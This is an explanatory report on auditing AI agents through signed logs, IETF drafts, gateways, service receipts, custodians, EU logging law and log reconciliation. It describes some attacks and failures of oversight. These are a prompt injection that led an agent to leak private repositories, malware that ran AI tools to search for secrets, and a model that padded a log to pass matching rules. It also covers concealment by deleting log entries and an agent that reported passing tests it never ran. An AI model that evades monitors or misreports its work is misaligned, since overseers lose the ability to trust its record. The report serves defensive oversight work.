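The authenticator also sends a heartbeat, a signed message showing that it is still running. If it sent one every minute and the messages stopped between 10:05 and 10:09, a reader would know that the record does not cover those minutes. An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but the gap will be visible. During the gap, the agent cannot use the authenticator's keys to reach a service, though it can edit files or use any other credentials it has found.

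Nobody has yet built the full system. Ganesan reviewed five known attacks and judged that the design would have blocked three and contained two, but these are estimates based on incident reports. Frequent requests for approval may lead people to approve actions without reading them, a question Ganesan leaves to future user studies.

### Two drafts at the IETF

Two IETF drafts from 2026 cover different halves of the problem. The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) covers the credentials that an agent presents, and the Agent Audit Trail covers the entries in its log. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and each version is valid for at most six months. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop the text further, but the draft is still far from being approved as a standard.

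AIMS began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) that combined existing standards without defining a new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity (the identity of running programs) adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. Minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026) record one of the drafters saying that such programs need a stable identifier that others can verify. A program must then prove with a credential that the identifier belongs to it. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's account of the March version, adds that each agent must have exactly one identifier and that the draft rejects static API keys, in effect long-lived passwords for programs.

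*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires eleven fields in every log entry: the entry's identifier, the time, the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action and its details, the outcome, a trust level, and the identifier and hash of the previous entry. It requires no field for the principal or the grant. An entry for a tool call may state what kind of authorisation the agent used, such as a bearer token, but this doesn't show what the agent had permission to do.

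The signature is optional in the draft, and the lowest trust level is for agents with no cryptographic identity. An entry can therefore meet the draft's requirements even if its agent identifier is only text that anyone could have typed. If an entry is signed, the signature is made with the agent's own key, whereas in Agent Authenticator the agent cannot access the signing key.

| | AIMS | Agent Audit Trail |
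|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an agent proves its identity and gets permission | How to write and link log entries |
| Main requirements | One identifier per agent, and a credential that proves ownership of it | Eleven fields per entry, including a hash of the previous entry |
| Principal and grant | Uses OAuth for permissions | No required field for either |
| Signature | The credential supports cryptographic proof of identity | Optional |
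| Standing | Draft adopted by a working group | Individual draft; its first version, of 29 March 2026, was due to expire on 29 September |

An operator could combine the two by writing the agent's AIMS identifier into the Agent Audit Trail's identifier field. An auditor comparing the log with a booking site's arrivals would also need the principal and the grant, so the operator would have to add fields for them.

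### Shared accounts and stolen keys

If the travel company runs forty assistants under one account at the booking site, the site's arrival record shows the same account for all of them. The session number still connects each visit to its log entries, but the site has to rely on the company to say which assistant made the visit. If each assistant had its own key, the site could tell them apart itself.

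A shared credential with broad powers also makes an attack look like ordinary work. In a 2025 case that Ganesan cites, someone planted instructions in a public code repository. An agent read them, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents. The agent needed no stolen password because one token covered every repository the user could reach.

Long-lived secrets remain common in tools for agents. Ganesan cites the security firm Astrix's analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Anyone who copies one of these static secrets can use it from another machine. In 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a programming package, and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers.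 The malicious code ran AI tools already installed on those computers to search for more secrets.

Agent Authenticator's rising counter can expose a copied key. If the real agent last signed with counter 41 and a thief signs with 42, the site accepts the thief's call. When the real agent next signs, it also uses 42, so the site detects that the counter has not risen and revokes the credential. The same happens if the thief skips ahead to 1,000. But the site discovers the copy only when the real agent makes another call. If the agent has finished its work for the week, the thief may be able to use the key for several days.

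Keeping the key in a security chip makes it much harder to copy. A malicious program on the same computer may instead send the authenticator something to sign. The authenticator should refuse requests from programs it did not start, but Ganesan concedes that this is a software check and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

An attacker may not need the key if planted text can get the agent to misuse it. Bu (2026), in a reply on the IETF working group's mailing list, therefore suggests separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses its credentials. If planted text misleads the planner, the other part still applies narrower rules. For example, a 300-euro limit could stop a 2,400-euro booking, but it would allow a 240-euro booking at the wrong hotel.

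The signature is valid both when an attacker steers the agent in this way and when a thief has copied the key, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell who was in control. An operator that discovers a key theft must also decide which entries it can still trust. A checkpoint that an outsider took before the theft helps, because every entry it covers already existed by then. The times written in the entries are not enough, because a thief with the key can backdate them.

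### Replacing keys

Operators replace keys regularly to limit the damage from a theft they haven't noticed. To check old entries, a reader then needs the old public keys and the dates each was valid. Sharif lists key rotation as an event an agent can log, but does not require the entry to name the old key or the new one. If the company replaced agent-17's key on Wednesday and recorded only "key rotation", a reader who had just the new key would see every earlier signature fail.

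The old key also shouldn't be enough to authorise its replacement. Otherwise, a thief who held it could announce a new key of their own, and every later entry would appear to come from agent-17. Agent Authenticator avoids this by requiring a person to sign a mandate for each new credential.

In that design, an agent running in the cloud gets a new key for every task, so an auditor who counted keys would mistake one busy assistant for many agents. Counting accounts instead would treat all of a traveller's agents as one. An agent identifier that stays the same when the key changes avoids both errors, as long as somebody keeps a list of the keys that belonged to it.

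### Passing work to other agents

An assistant may start a second agent to compare hotels while it looks for flights. If both use the same key and session, nobody can tell from the signatures which of them made a booking. The Agent Audit Trail draft requires a separate session for each parallel path, and requires the entry recording the delegation to refer to the new session. However, its list of fields for that entry includes the second agent's identifier but not the session.

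The permission has to pass down the chain as well. *OpenID Connect for Agents* shows a single step, from a user to one agent. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token carries a longer chain of delegation that others can verify cryptographically. Under Agent Authenticator, each agent in the chain needs its own key and its own mandate. Each new mandate must not allow any service or action that the previous one did not, and must not last longer. If the traveller's assistant may search and book until six o'clock, it can let a second agent search until noon. The second agent cannot give a third one permission to book.

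That rule compares each new mandate only with the one above it. The assistant is allowed to make one booking of up to 300 euros. If it started two agents and gave each the same permission, neither agent's mandate would exceed the assistant's, but together the agents could make two bookings costing 600 euros. The booking site could prevent this by counting all bookings against the traveller's original grant, but only if both agents' requests included a reference to that grant.

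## Who should write the record, and who may read it?

A booking site can count the bookings that two agents make under one grant, because it receives them, but it cannot observe what either agent did on an airline's site or on the travel company's own computers. Any writer of the record will miss something and could get the record wrong. The table compares four possible writers.

| Writer | What it sees | Who could corrupt the record | Main cost |
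|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, model replies, failed attempts, local file edits, calls to every service | The operator, or an agent that takes over the machine | Very little; sometimes one line of code |
| Gateway run by the operator | Every call that passes through it | The operator | A delay on each call, and the work of sending all traffic through it |
| Service that receives the call | Calls that reach it, and their effects | The service | Each service must build and run the recorder |
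| Outside custodian | Only what others send it | The sender beforehand, or sender and custodian together | Fees, secure storage and a second copy of sensitive data |

### Self-recording

The harness usually writes the record because it can do so without anyone else's cooperation. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) observes that every commercial monitoring product for agents records on the agent's side, either inside the agent's software or in the operator's own systems. These products keep the prompts, the model's reasoning and its choice of tools. A developer needs these to work out, for example, why an agent booked the wrong hotel, and the booking site never sees them.

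Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free Python package of the same name, by Brian Kuan, that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals into a hash-chained file. A developer can add this self-recording with one line of code, and the package can import records from monitoring tools the company already runs. Anyone can check the chain without a key, an account or the vendor's permission.

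Kuan says a company would install a log that it can't quietly edit because "it closes deals". When a security team asks what an agent did with the customer's data, the vendor can hand over a file that the customer can test. Kuan says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying the package out. He expects more pressure from insurers and from standards such as AIUC-1, which now requires tamper-evident logging of agents.

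Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, since a vendor that alone holds its chain could still rewrite it.

### Gateways and HANSARD's five observation points

A gateway is a separate program that an agent's outgoing calls pass through. A faulty or manipulated agent cannot edit the gateway's record as easily as one kept in its own process, but the operator can still edit it. The developers of Pipelock, a security gateway that Figuera surveyed, rank signing inside the agent's process as the weakest arrangement. Pipelock currently does its signing in a separate program that the operator runs, and its developers list signing by an independent third party as future work.

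Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, consider where to put recorders when the agents, and perhaps some of the recorders, may be trying to defeat a later investigation. They choose five points that an agent must pass through to act:

1. **Model call:** the travel assistant asks its AI model what to do next.
2. **Tool call:** it sends the booking site a search or an order.
3. **Message to another agent:** it asks a second agent to compare hotels.
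4. **Memory write:** it saves the traveller's favourite hotel for later visits.
5. **Delegation:** it gives the second agent permission to search.

The recorders are not agents, so text planted on a web page cannot persuade one to skip an entry. Each keeps its signing key in a protected area of the processor and numbers its entries separately for each channel. In the hotel visit, the tool-call recorder would number the eleven searches and the booking from 1 to 12. If the log jumped from 7 to 9, the system would raise an alarm as soon as entry 9 arrived. Whoever removed entry 8 could not renumber the later entries without the recorder's key.

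As with a hash chain, the numbering alone cannot show that the last entry is missing. An action that never passes a recorder gets no number. HANSARD therefore requires the operator to sign and publish, before the agents start work, a list of the channels the recorders cover and the known channels they don't. An investigator can then tell a lost record from one that never existed.

HANSARD also limits what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence. An intact and complete log from one recorder supports a description of events. A claim about what caused the harm also requires replaying the run with particular actions removed. Naming a responsible person or organisation requires agreement between recorders under separate control. Sardianos and colleagues require this agreement because a party that controls part of the logging can cheat undetected within its own systems, but another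 party's record may contradict it.

The HANSARD architecture also includes a measure of responsibility shared among agents. Nobody has yet built it as a working system, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether an operator could practically record at all five points at production volumes.

### Committing the entry before the action

A gateway can hold back an action until it has written a log entry. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a gateway called AgentBound that evaluates each action before releasing it. AgentBound consults the agent's grant, a set of rules signed by its owner, and the receiving site's description of what the action does, including whether anyone can reverse it. It then applies the strictest of the three verdicts.

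In their example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The grant permits the launch, but the owner's rules call for a review, so a person must approve it. When the evaluation ends, the agent signs a receipt, and the gateway then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. The receipt identifies the exact version of the owner's rules, so an auditor can repeat the evaluation and check that it gives the same verdict.

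However, Kaul and colleagues only assume that each receipt reaches an append-only log. If the gateway released the campaign and the log then failed to store the receipt, the campaign would run without a record. A stricter procedure for the hotel booking would be:

1. The gateway sends an entry for the proposed booking to a log that someone else keeps.
2. The log returns a signed acknowledgement.
3. The gateway forwards the order to the booking site.
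4. The gateway adds a second entry with the site's reply.

If the gateway crashes after step 2, the log has an entry for a booking that never happened. If it crashes after step 3, the booking happened but the log lacks its outcome. In both cases the entry is unfinished, so an auditor knows to ask the site. If the gateway wrote its only entry after the booking, a crash between the two could leave a real booking with no entry.

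The disadvantage is that each action has to wait for the log, and the agent must stop when the log is unreachable. An operator could reserve the procedure for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and record actions such as searches after they happen. The procedure also does not cover calls that bypass the gateway. Kaul and colleagues propose measuring how many forbidden actions still reach their target, but have not yet published results.

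### Sello's receipts from the receiving service

Figuera argues that the service receiving a call should write the record, because it observes the call directly and the operator does not control it. Sello, the protocol that Figuera built on this idea, would handle the hotel booking as follows:

1. The traveller obtains an access token for the agent. The token contains the traveller's public encryption key and carries its issuer's signature, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
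2. The agent presents the token and orders the room. The booking site checks the signature and reads the traveller's key from the token.
3. The site makes or refuses the booking.
4. The site writes a receipt containing the type of call, hashes of the request and the reply, the result, and the time.
5. The site encrypts the receipt so that only the traveller can read it, then signs it with the site's own key.
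6. The site sends the receipt to a public log whose checkpoints outside witnesses countersign. The log returns an inclusion proof.

To review the visit, the traveller computes a hash of the token and retrieves every receipt labelled with that hash from the log. The traveller's software then checks each receipt's inclusion proof and signature and decrypts its contents. The travel company cannot forge or read these receipts because it lacks the site's signing key and the traveller's decryption key. This protection also depends on who issues the token, since a travel company that issued it could insert its own encryption key and receive receipts meant for the traveller.

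A receipt contains only hashes of the request and reply, so it reveals more about a logged action than about an omitted one. If the agent's log includes the booking, the traveller can hash the logged request and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the log omits a second booking, the receipt shows a successful call at 10:08 but not the hotel or the price, unless the site put them in an optional field. Otherwise, the traveller would have to ask the site for those details.

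Sello also limits the use of a stolen signing key. Suppose a thief copies the booking site's key, the site revokes it from Wednesday noon, and on Friday the thief signs a false receipt dated Monday. Sello uses the time the public log added the receipt, which is Friday, and so rejects it. Any false receipts the thief got into the log before Wednesday noon would still pass.

Receipts require little computation. A signed and encrypted receipt takes 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. Creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, and verifying one took about 0.28. At the slightly slower rate that Figuera measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These timings come from a laptop running other work, with a mock log inside the test program, so they exclude network delays and any delay at a public log. The site can return the booking to the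 agent before sending the receipt, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but the receipt could be lost in between.

Adoption is the larger problem. Figuera states that no service has adopted Sello and that services currently have no reason to. That could change if a law required receipts, payment companies refused to settle transactions without them, or customers paid more for services that provide them, but none of these has happened yet.

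Other designs avoid the problem by keeping the signature on the agent's side. In six of the seven rival designs that Figuera surveyed, the signer is the agent, its platform, or a proxy that the operator would normally run. In the seventh, Signet, a tool server can sign its own responses. Figuera's comparison table does not list this feature for Signet, although the paper's text describes it.

The receiving service has its own interests, so a site that earns commission might sign a receipt for a booking nobody made. As a partial remedy, Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real booking would normally also produce one from the payment company. Receipts also cannot show actions that involve no service, and a public log may not return every receipt it holds.

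### An outside custodian

Under a fourth arrangement, the operator writes and signs the entries, but an independent company keeps them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, specifies how this could work, building on SCITT, the IETF's framework for signed statements in public or shared logs. The draft covers "material actions", such as payments, contracts, access to regulated data and commitments that are hard to undo. The hotel booking would count, but the eleven searches probably would not.

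The custodian must reject an entry unless its signature is valid, its hash follows from the previous entry's, its sequence number is the next one, and the operator captured it no more than 300 seconds before submitting it. If the entry passes these checks, the custodian issues a receipt. The operator can therefore edit an entry for up to five minutes, but not once the custodian holds a copy.

Emirdag's draft keeps one chain for each agent. Each entry needs the previous entry's hash, so the software has to queue entries when an agent makes several payments at once. The draft also requires new signing keys every year, secure hardware to hold them, and storage that cannot overwrite old entries. These requirements make it more expensive than a log on the operator's own disk.

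Emirdag expects a gap in the sequence numbers to reveal a suppressed action. This works if the operator numbers an entry and then withholds it. If the operator's software drops the action before numbering it, the next action gets that number, leaving no gap. The draft also allows the custodian to assign numbers on arrival, in which case withheld entries never leave gaps.

K-Veritas, the service that Keita and Homan built for research experiments, registers with its custodian every run made under its observer, including failed and interrupted ones. A researcher who runs an experiment twenty times under the observer therefore cannot submit the best result as if it came from the only run. Runs made without the observer are still not counted. An operator could similarly have a gateway register every attempted action with the custodian, including refused ones.

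Emirdag requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. This independence may be hard to maintain if the operator pays the custodian and can switch to a competitor. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and custodian could together fabricate or suppress evidence, and that anyone relying only on that custodian's receipts would not detect it.

### Signed records across organisations

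When agents from two companies make a deal, each company records only part of what happened. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. A marketplace settling the dispute would need the buyer's records to see when the limit changed and the seller's to see what the agent accepted.

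Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions and that all the companies use a shared identity system. A signature commits the company to its account, though it does not prove that the action took place. A seller that signed a record of a sale at one price would contradict itself if it later produced a record showing a different price. Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before either commits. If the seller's system had required this and the buyer had reviewed the statement, the buyer could have noticed the excess before the purchase.

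Under Sardianos and colleagues' proposal, each company continuously publishes the root hashes of its log and reveals the entries only under legal process, with inclusion proofs. A court could then check that an entry is the one the company recorded at the time. A marketplace can require such arrangements of its participants, but no central authority can impose them on everyone on the open internet.

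### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) requires logging for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. An assistant that only books hotels would probably not count as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider, through its design | The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
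| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 requires the recorded events to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article sets additional requirements for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd.

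The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 12 does not specify who must write the log. A harness controlled by the operator can do the required recording, and the article does not require a second record from an independent party. Emirdag's draft links Article 12 to "tamper-resistant logging", but the article itself does not mention tampering.

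Two unfinished standards would add detail. The European one is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). iTeh, an online seller of standards, lists the draft as sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

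Under the draft, providers should choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. When a hazard could cause irreversible harm, they must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify that harm, which could mean much longer than six months. An expected change that fails to happen also counts as an event, so if an agent should have asked for approval and did not, the missing request could be something to log. CEN defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so unaltered entries alone would not be enough to claim integrity under this standard.

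The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers common logging capabilities for AI systems. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the European draft refers to it. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that neither standard was complete. DIN, the German standards body, lists the German version as a project in its entry for the 2026 edition, *Artificial intelligence*.

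### Privacy and retention

Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a detailed log of an agent can amount to a detailed log of its user. A second record gives another organisation that information, and an append-only log may make it impossible to remove. EU data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Emirdag's draft, however, forbids the custodian from ever deleting an admitted entry and leaves erasure to whoever runs the service.

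One response is to store hashes in place of the data. Help Net Security reports that Halo-record keeps only hashes and a summary of each call, never the raw details, and removes from the summary anything that matches common formats for secrets and personal data. Such a filter may recognise a card number but miss a sentence about a traveller's illness.

Hashing also gives weak protection to anything a reader can guess. If an entry contained only the hash of a whole-euro price up to 300, a reader could hash all 300 possible prices and find the match. A date of birth within the past century has about 36,500 possibilities, which a laptop can try almost instantly. Emirdag's draft replaces sensitive fields with plain hashes, so this attack would work on short fields. The usual defence is to add a long random number to each value before hashing it and store that number elsewhere. Deleting the number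 later makes guessing infeasible, even though the hash remains in the log.

Encryption protects short values as well as long ones, but it does not hide who was active and when. Each Sello receipt has an unencrypted label that identifies the service that signed it and contains the hash of the agent's token. Anyone who has seen the token can compute that hash. If an agent showed the same token to a hotel site and a medical clinic, the hotel site could find the clinic's receipts in the public log, though it could not read their encrypted contents. Using a separate token for each service would prevent this. Emirdag's custodian can verify a chain without opening the entries, but the visible part of each entry shows the agent's identifier, the time and the sequence number. A competitor who had those details could see how busy a company's agent was each day.

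Only the owner can decrypt a Sello receipt, so losing the key makes every past receipt unreadable. An owner could destroy the key on purpose to keep the contents from being read, but this would affect every receipt at once. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt each receipt to a regulator. The regulator could then investigate without the owner's cooperation, but the owner would no longer control who reads the record.

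Sardianos and colleagues propose separate retention periods for the entries and their hashes. They consider the six-month minimum short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed or a lawsuit can last, while hashes are small enough to keep for years. The travel company might delete a booking's details after a year and keep only the published hash. If the traveller still had a copy of the entry, an investigator could check it against that hash.

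## How is a list of arrivals reconciled with a record of actions?

An investigator who has a booking site's arrival record, an agent's action log and the site's record of effects must still work out which entries describe the same event. Reconciling two records of the same events means looking for each entry's counterpart in the other record and explaining every entry that has none. Accountants do this when they compare a company's cash book with its bank statement.

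### The matching procedure

For agents' visits to a platform, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the period, the actions in scope and any exemptions before opening the records.
2. Get each record from the party that wrote it, and check its hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
3. Sort all the records by identity and session, and list every session that appears in one record but not in another.
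4. Within each session, pair log entries with effects. Match first on the correlation number, an identifier that the harness attaches to a call and that both sides record. If it is missing, match on the action and its arguments, such as the hotel, dates and price, and use the time to choose between similar candidates.
5. Cross off both entries after pairing them, so that one effect cannot account for two log entries.
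6. List the log entries that have no effect, and then the effects that have no log entry.
7. Check each paired action against the agent's grant, and check the log's sequence numbers for gaps.
8. Assign each leftover to a type of mismatch, and look for a further record that would explain it.

The comparison has to be limited to the kinds of action that should appear in both records. A search creates no reservation, so an auditor who included searches from the hotel visit would find eleven log entries with no matching reservation, and none of these mismatches would indicate a problem.

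An auditor checking one day's bookings also needs the previous evening's arrivals, because an agent admitted at 23:58 may book a room at 00:03. Clocks also differ between systems. In Zhao's example of an agent that emails documents, the agent's log records an email at 10:02:14 and the mail gateway records it at 10:02:15. If the auditor matched only identical times, they would wrongly report one invented email and one missing email.

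If the correlation number is missing, the match depends on the arguments. Nian and colleagues separately measure a log's action coverage (whether the relevant actions appear) and its record fidelity (whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action). A log whose entries all read only "booking made" could have perfect coverage and still be useless for matching. Zhao finds a similar weakness in AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient.

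Exemptions cover entries that legitimately have no counterpart. An auditor who can add them after seeing the unmatched entries can explain away almost anything. When Dai and colleagues compared harnesses' records with an outside ledger of their traffic, they exempted text that a harness legitimately writes itself. They defined each exemption by an entry's place in the record, not its content. With the exemptions they had named beforehand, 37 of the 115 unaltered records in one set still had false alarms. Most of these arose because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the model-traffic part of the ledger had no copy of it. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of these after reading the records, so they did not count the result as a clean measurement.

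Crossing off matched entries closes another loophole. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their matching rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences, because the first version of the rules checked only whether each sentence appeared in the ledger. A version that let each ledger entry match just once stopped this after a small repair, but it also raised a few false alarms. At a booking site, the same loophole would let a harness log one 240-euro booking twice and match both entries to a single reservation.

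### An invented day at a booking site

In this invented example, the check covers every order in one day that changes something at the site (bookings, changes and cancellations). The site admits agents A, B and C for one session each, and each session is labelled with its agent's letter.

| Session | In the arrival record? | Actions in the agent's log | Effects in the site's record | Unlogged effects |
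|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | No log | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 sessions | 21 | 25 | 4 |

The site recorded 25 effects, but the agents logged 21 actions. Of the four extra effects, two were under session B and two were under session D, a session the site never admitted.

Equal totals alone prove little. If A had left out a cancellation and logged a booking that never happened, both totals would still be 12. So suppose the auditor has matched individual entries and found an effect for each of A's 12 logged actions and each of B's nine.

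B's two leftovers are cancellations at 16:40 and 16:42, but its log ends at 16:31, after nine entries. The harness may have crashed, or B's operator may have cut off the end of the log. If the site holds a checkpoint showing eleven entries, the operator has removed two. If a checkpoint from the close of the session shows nine, nobody had logged the cancellations, and the auditor still has to find out why. The company that hosts B's AI model may have its own copy of each call to the model, as Dai and colleagues found with one provider. If the model asked for the cancellations, the harness failed to log them. If it did not, either the harness sent them unprompted or someone else used B's session.

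D has no log, so the auditor can find it only by comparing arrivals with effects. Sessions opened through the site's phone app may never reach the arrival list, or someone may have forged a session. The site's sign-in server should show whether it ever issued session D, and if the two orders carry signatures, the public key may identify the sender. The fact that B and D each have two unexplained effects is not evidence that B's operator was responsible for both pairs.

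C's records agree completely but reveal the least about what it did. C may have found no suitable hotel. It may instead have copied prices from thousands of pages, which changes nothing at the site, or done all its work on another site. The booking site's web-access log would show which pages C requested, but not what C did elsewhere.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, gives a formal version of the match between logged actions and effects. Let D be the changes observed in a set of files or other objects between the start and end of an agent's run. (This D has nothing to do with session D.) Let S be the actions that the log marks as approved and successfully executed. Reduce each change and each action to a pair consisting of an operation and its target, such as "delete, report.pdf". The log passes if

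pairs(D) = pairs(S).

Both sides are multisets (collections in which repeats count), so two bookings at the same hotel need two log entries. The test fails if the agent made an unapproved change, the log contains a change that never happened, the log marks a silently failed action as successful, or an approved action hit the wrong target. Metere inserted these faults into simulated runs, and the test found all of them. This result follows almost directly from the test's definition.

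The pairs leave out an action's contents. If a person approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the log still passes. Similarly, a booking site would miss a 2,400-euro reservation logged at 240 euros unless each pair included the price. The test also misses an agent that only reads data, and it can credit the agent with a change that someone else made to the same target. If the auditor works out D by comparing only the start and end of the day, D will omit a booking that someone made at noon and cancelled at one o'clock. A site's running list of events avoids this last problem.

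### Occurrence and completeness in auditing

Financial auditors match records in both directions because each direction tests something different. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees audits of US listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, a company that presents its accounts implicitly claims both occurrence and completeness, the two terms Zhao borrows.

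An auditor tests occurrence (whether the logged actions happened) by starting from the log and looking for the effect of each action. To test completeness (whether every action was logged), the auditor starts from the site's record and looks in the log for the action behind each effect. An auditor who starts from B's log finds a genuine effect for all nine actions and sees no problem. The auditor finds the two unlogged cancellations only by starting from the site's record.

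Other parts of the standard apply to agents with little change. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company and when the auditor obtains it directly. If the company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor should test whether the company has modified it, or test the company's controls over it. An auditor of the travel company should therefore ask the booking site itself for the arrival record.

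The PCAOB standard also treats a company's answers to questions as insufficient evidence by themselves. Asking an agent what it did has a similar weakness. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports on their sessions with the logs of those sessions. In one case, the agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. The paper does not count such reports as fabrications, since the agent may well have believed what it reported.

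Auditors often test a sample of transactions, but the PCAOB says they might examine every item when, for example, the procedure can be automated. Matching agents' records usually can be, because software can read both sets. A sample can easily miss omissions when they are rare. For example, a random sample of four of B's eleven effects would miss both unlogged cancellations about 38 per cent of the time.

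### What a mismatch can mean

When two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires auditors to do the further work needed to resolve the disagreement and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Auditors should not simply assume that the outside source is right. For each type of mismatch, the table gives an example of an innocent explanation, an example of one involving concealment, and a record that could help tell them apart.

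| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Concealing explanation | Record that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival without actions | The agent found nothing to do, or only read pages | It acted under another session or on another platform | The site's web-access log; a gateway's record of the agent's outgoing calls |
| Action without an arrival | The site lost the arrival entry, or admitted the agent before the period began | Someone stole or forged a session | The sign-in server's list of sessions it issued; the key that signed the order |
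| Effect without a log entry | The harness crashed or dropped the entry | The operator withheld the entry or deleted it | An outside checkpoint of the log; the model provider's copy of the calls |
| Log entry without an effect | The order failed, or the site lost it | The operator invented the entry to show work that nobody did | The site's signed reply; the payment company's record |
| Action beyond its grant | The grant changed during the session, or the site added a tax after the order | The agent ignored its limit or used another agent's grant | The authorisation server's dated history of grants; the original signed order |
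| Gap in sequence numbers | The numbering skips after a restart, or storage lost an entry | Someone deleted an entry | An outside copy or checkpoint; effects recorded during the gap |

Even a harness built around an append-only log can produce mismatches when it crashes, as *L3M* (2026) acknowledges of its own. If a harness crashes before recording a booking's result and then repeats the call, it could create a second reservation. If both attempts carry the same correlation number, the site can recognise the repeat and keep one reservation, and the auditor can see why one booking took two attempts.

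A perfect match can also mislead if both records omit the same things. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports a test with financial agents in which the researchers deleted tool calls from the records of repeated runs. The scores for agreement between runs stayed perfect, but a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed the deletions. Comparing the two records would find nothing if both omitted a call, or if an action had an outside effect that neither covered. Two logs from one operator's software may well have the same omissions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the operator's log and the site's.

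### Making both sides log each message

Reconciliation is easier if the parties create matching entries as they communicate. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does this for computers run by organisations that may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. The entries' sequence numbers must increase but can skip values, which lets designers use timestamps as sequence numbers, so a gap between two numbers is not evidence of a deletion.

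If the travel company and the booking site both used PeerReview, a hotel order would go as follows:

1. The company's node logs that it is sending the order, and signs the new entry's number and hash.
2. It sends the order together with this signature, the entry's number and the previous hash.
3. The site's node recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the check fails, it discards the order.
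4. The site's node logs the order as received, and replies with the signed number and hash of its own new entry.

Each side then holds the other's signed commitment that it logged the order. If the company later produces a log that does not match its commitment, the site can prove that the company tampered with the log. The site cannot invent an order from the company, because its entry for a received message must include the sender's signature.

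Other nodes act as witnesses for each node. They collect its signed hashes and demand the log entries between them, which exposes a node that keeps two versions of its log. They also feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare the results with the logged outputs. A witness that finds proof of misbehaviour marks the node as exposed. If a node merely fails to answer, others mark it as suspected until it does. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee two properties:

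- **Completeness:** if a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it permanently. If a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one faulty node involved.
- **Accuracy:** no correct node permanently suspects another correct node, and none ever exposes one.

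Completeness here means that the system catches every observable fault, not that a log contains every event. The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

1. The software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
2. A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender keeps resending it.
3. The hash function is secure.
4. Each node has a key pair tied to one unique identity, and no faulty node can forge a correct node's signature.
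5. Each node has a reference copy of the other nodes' software.
6. For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

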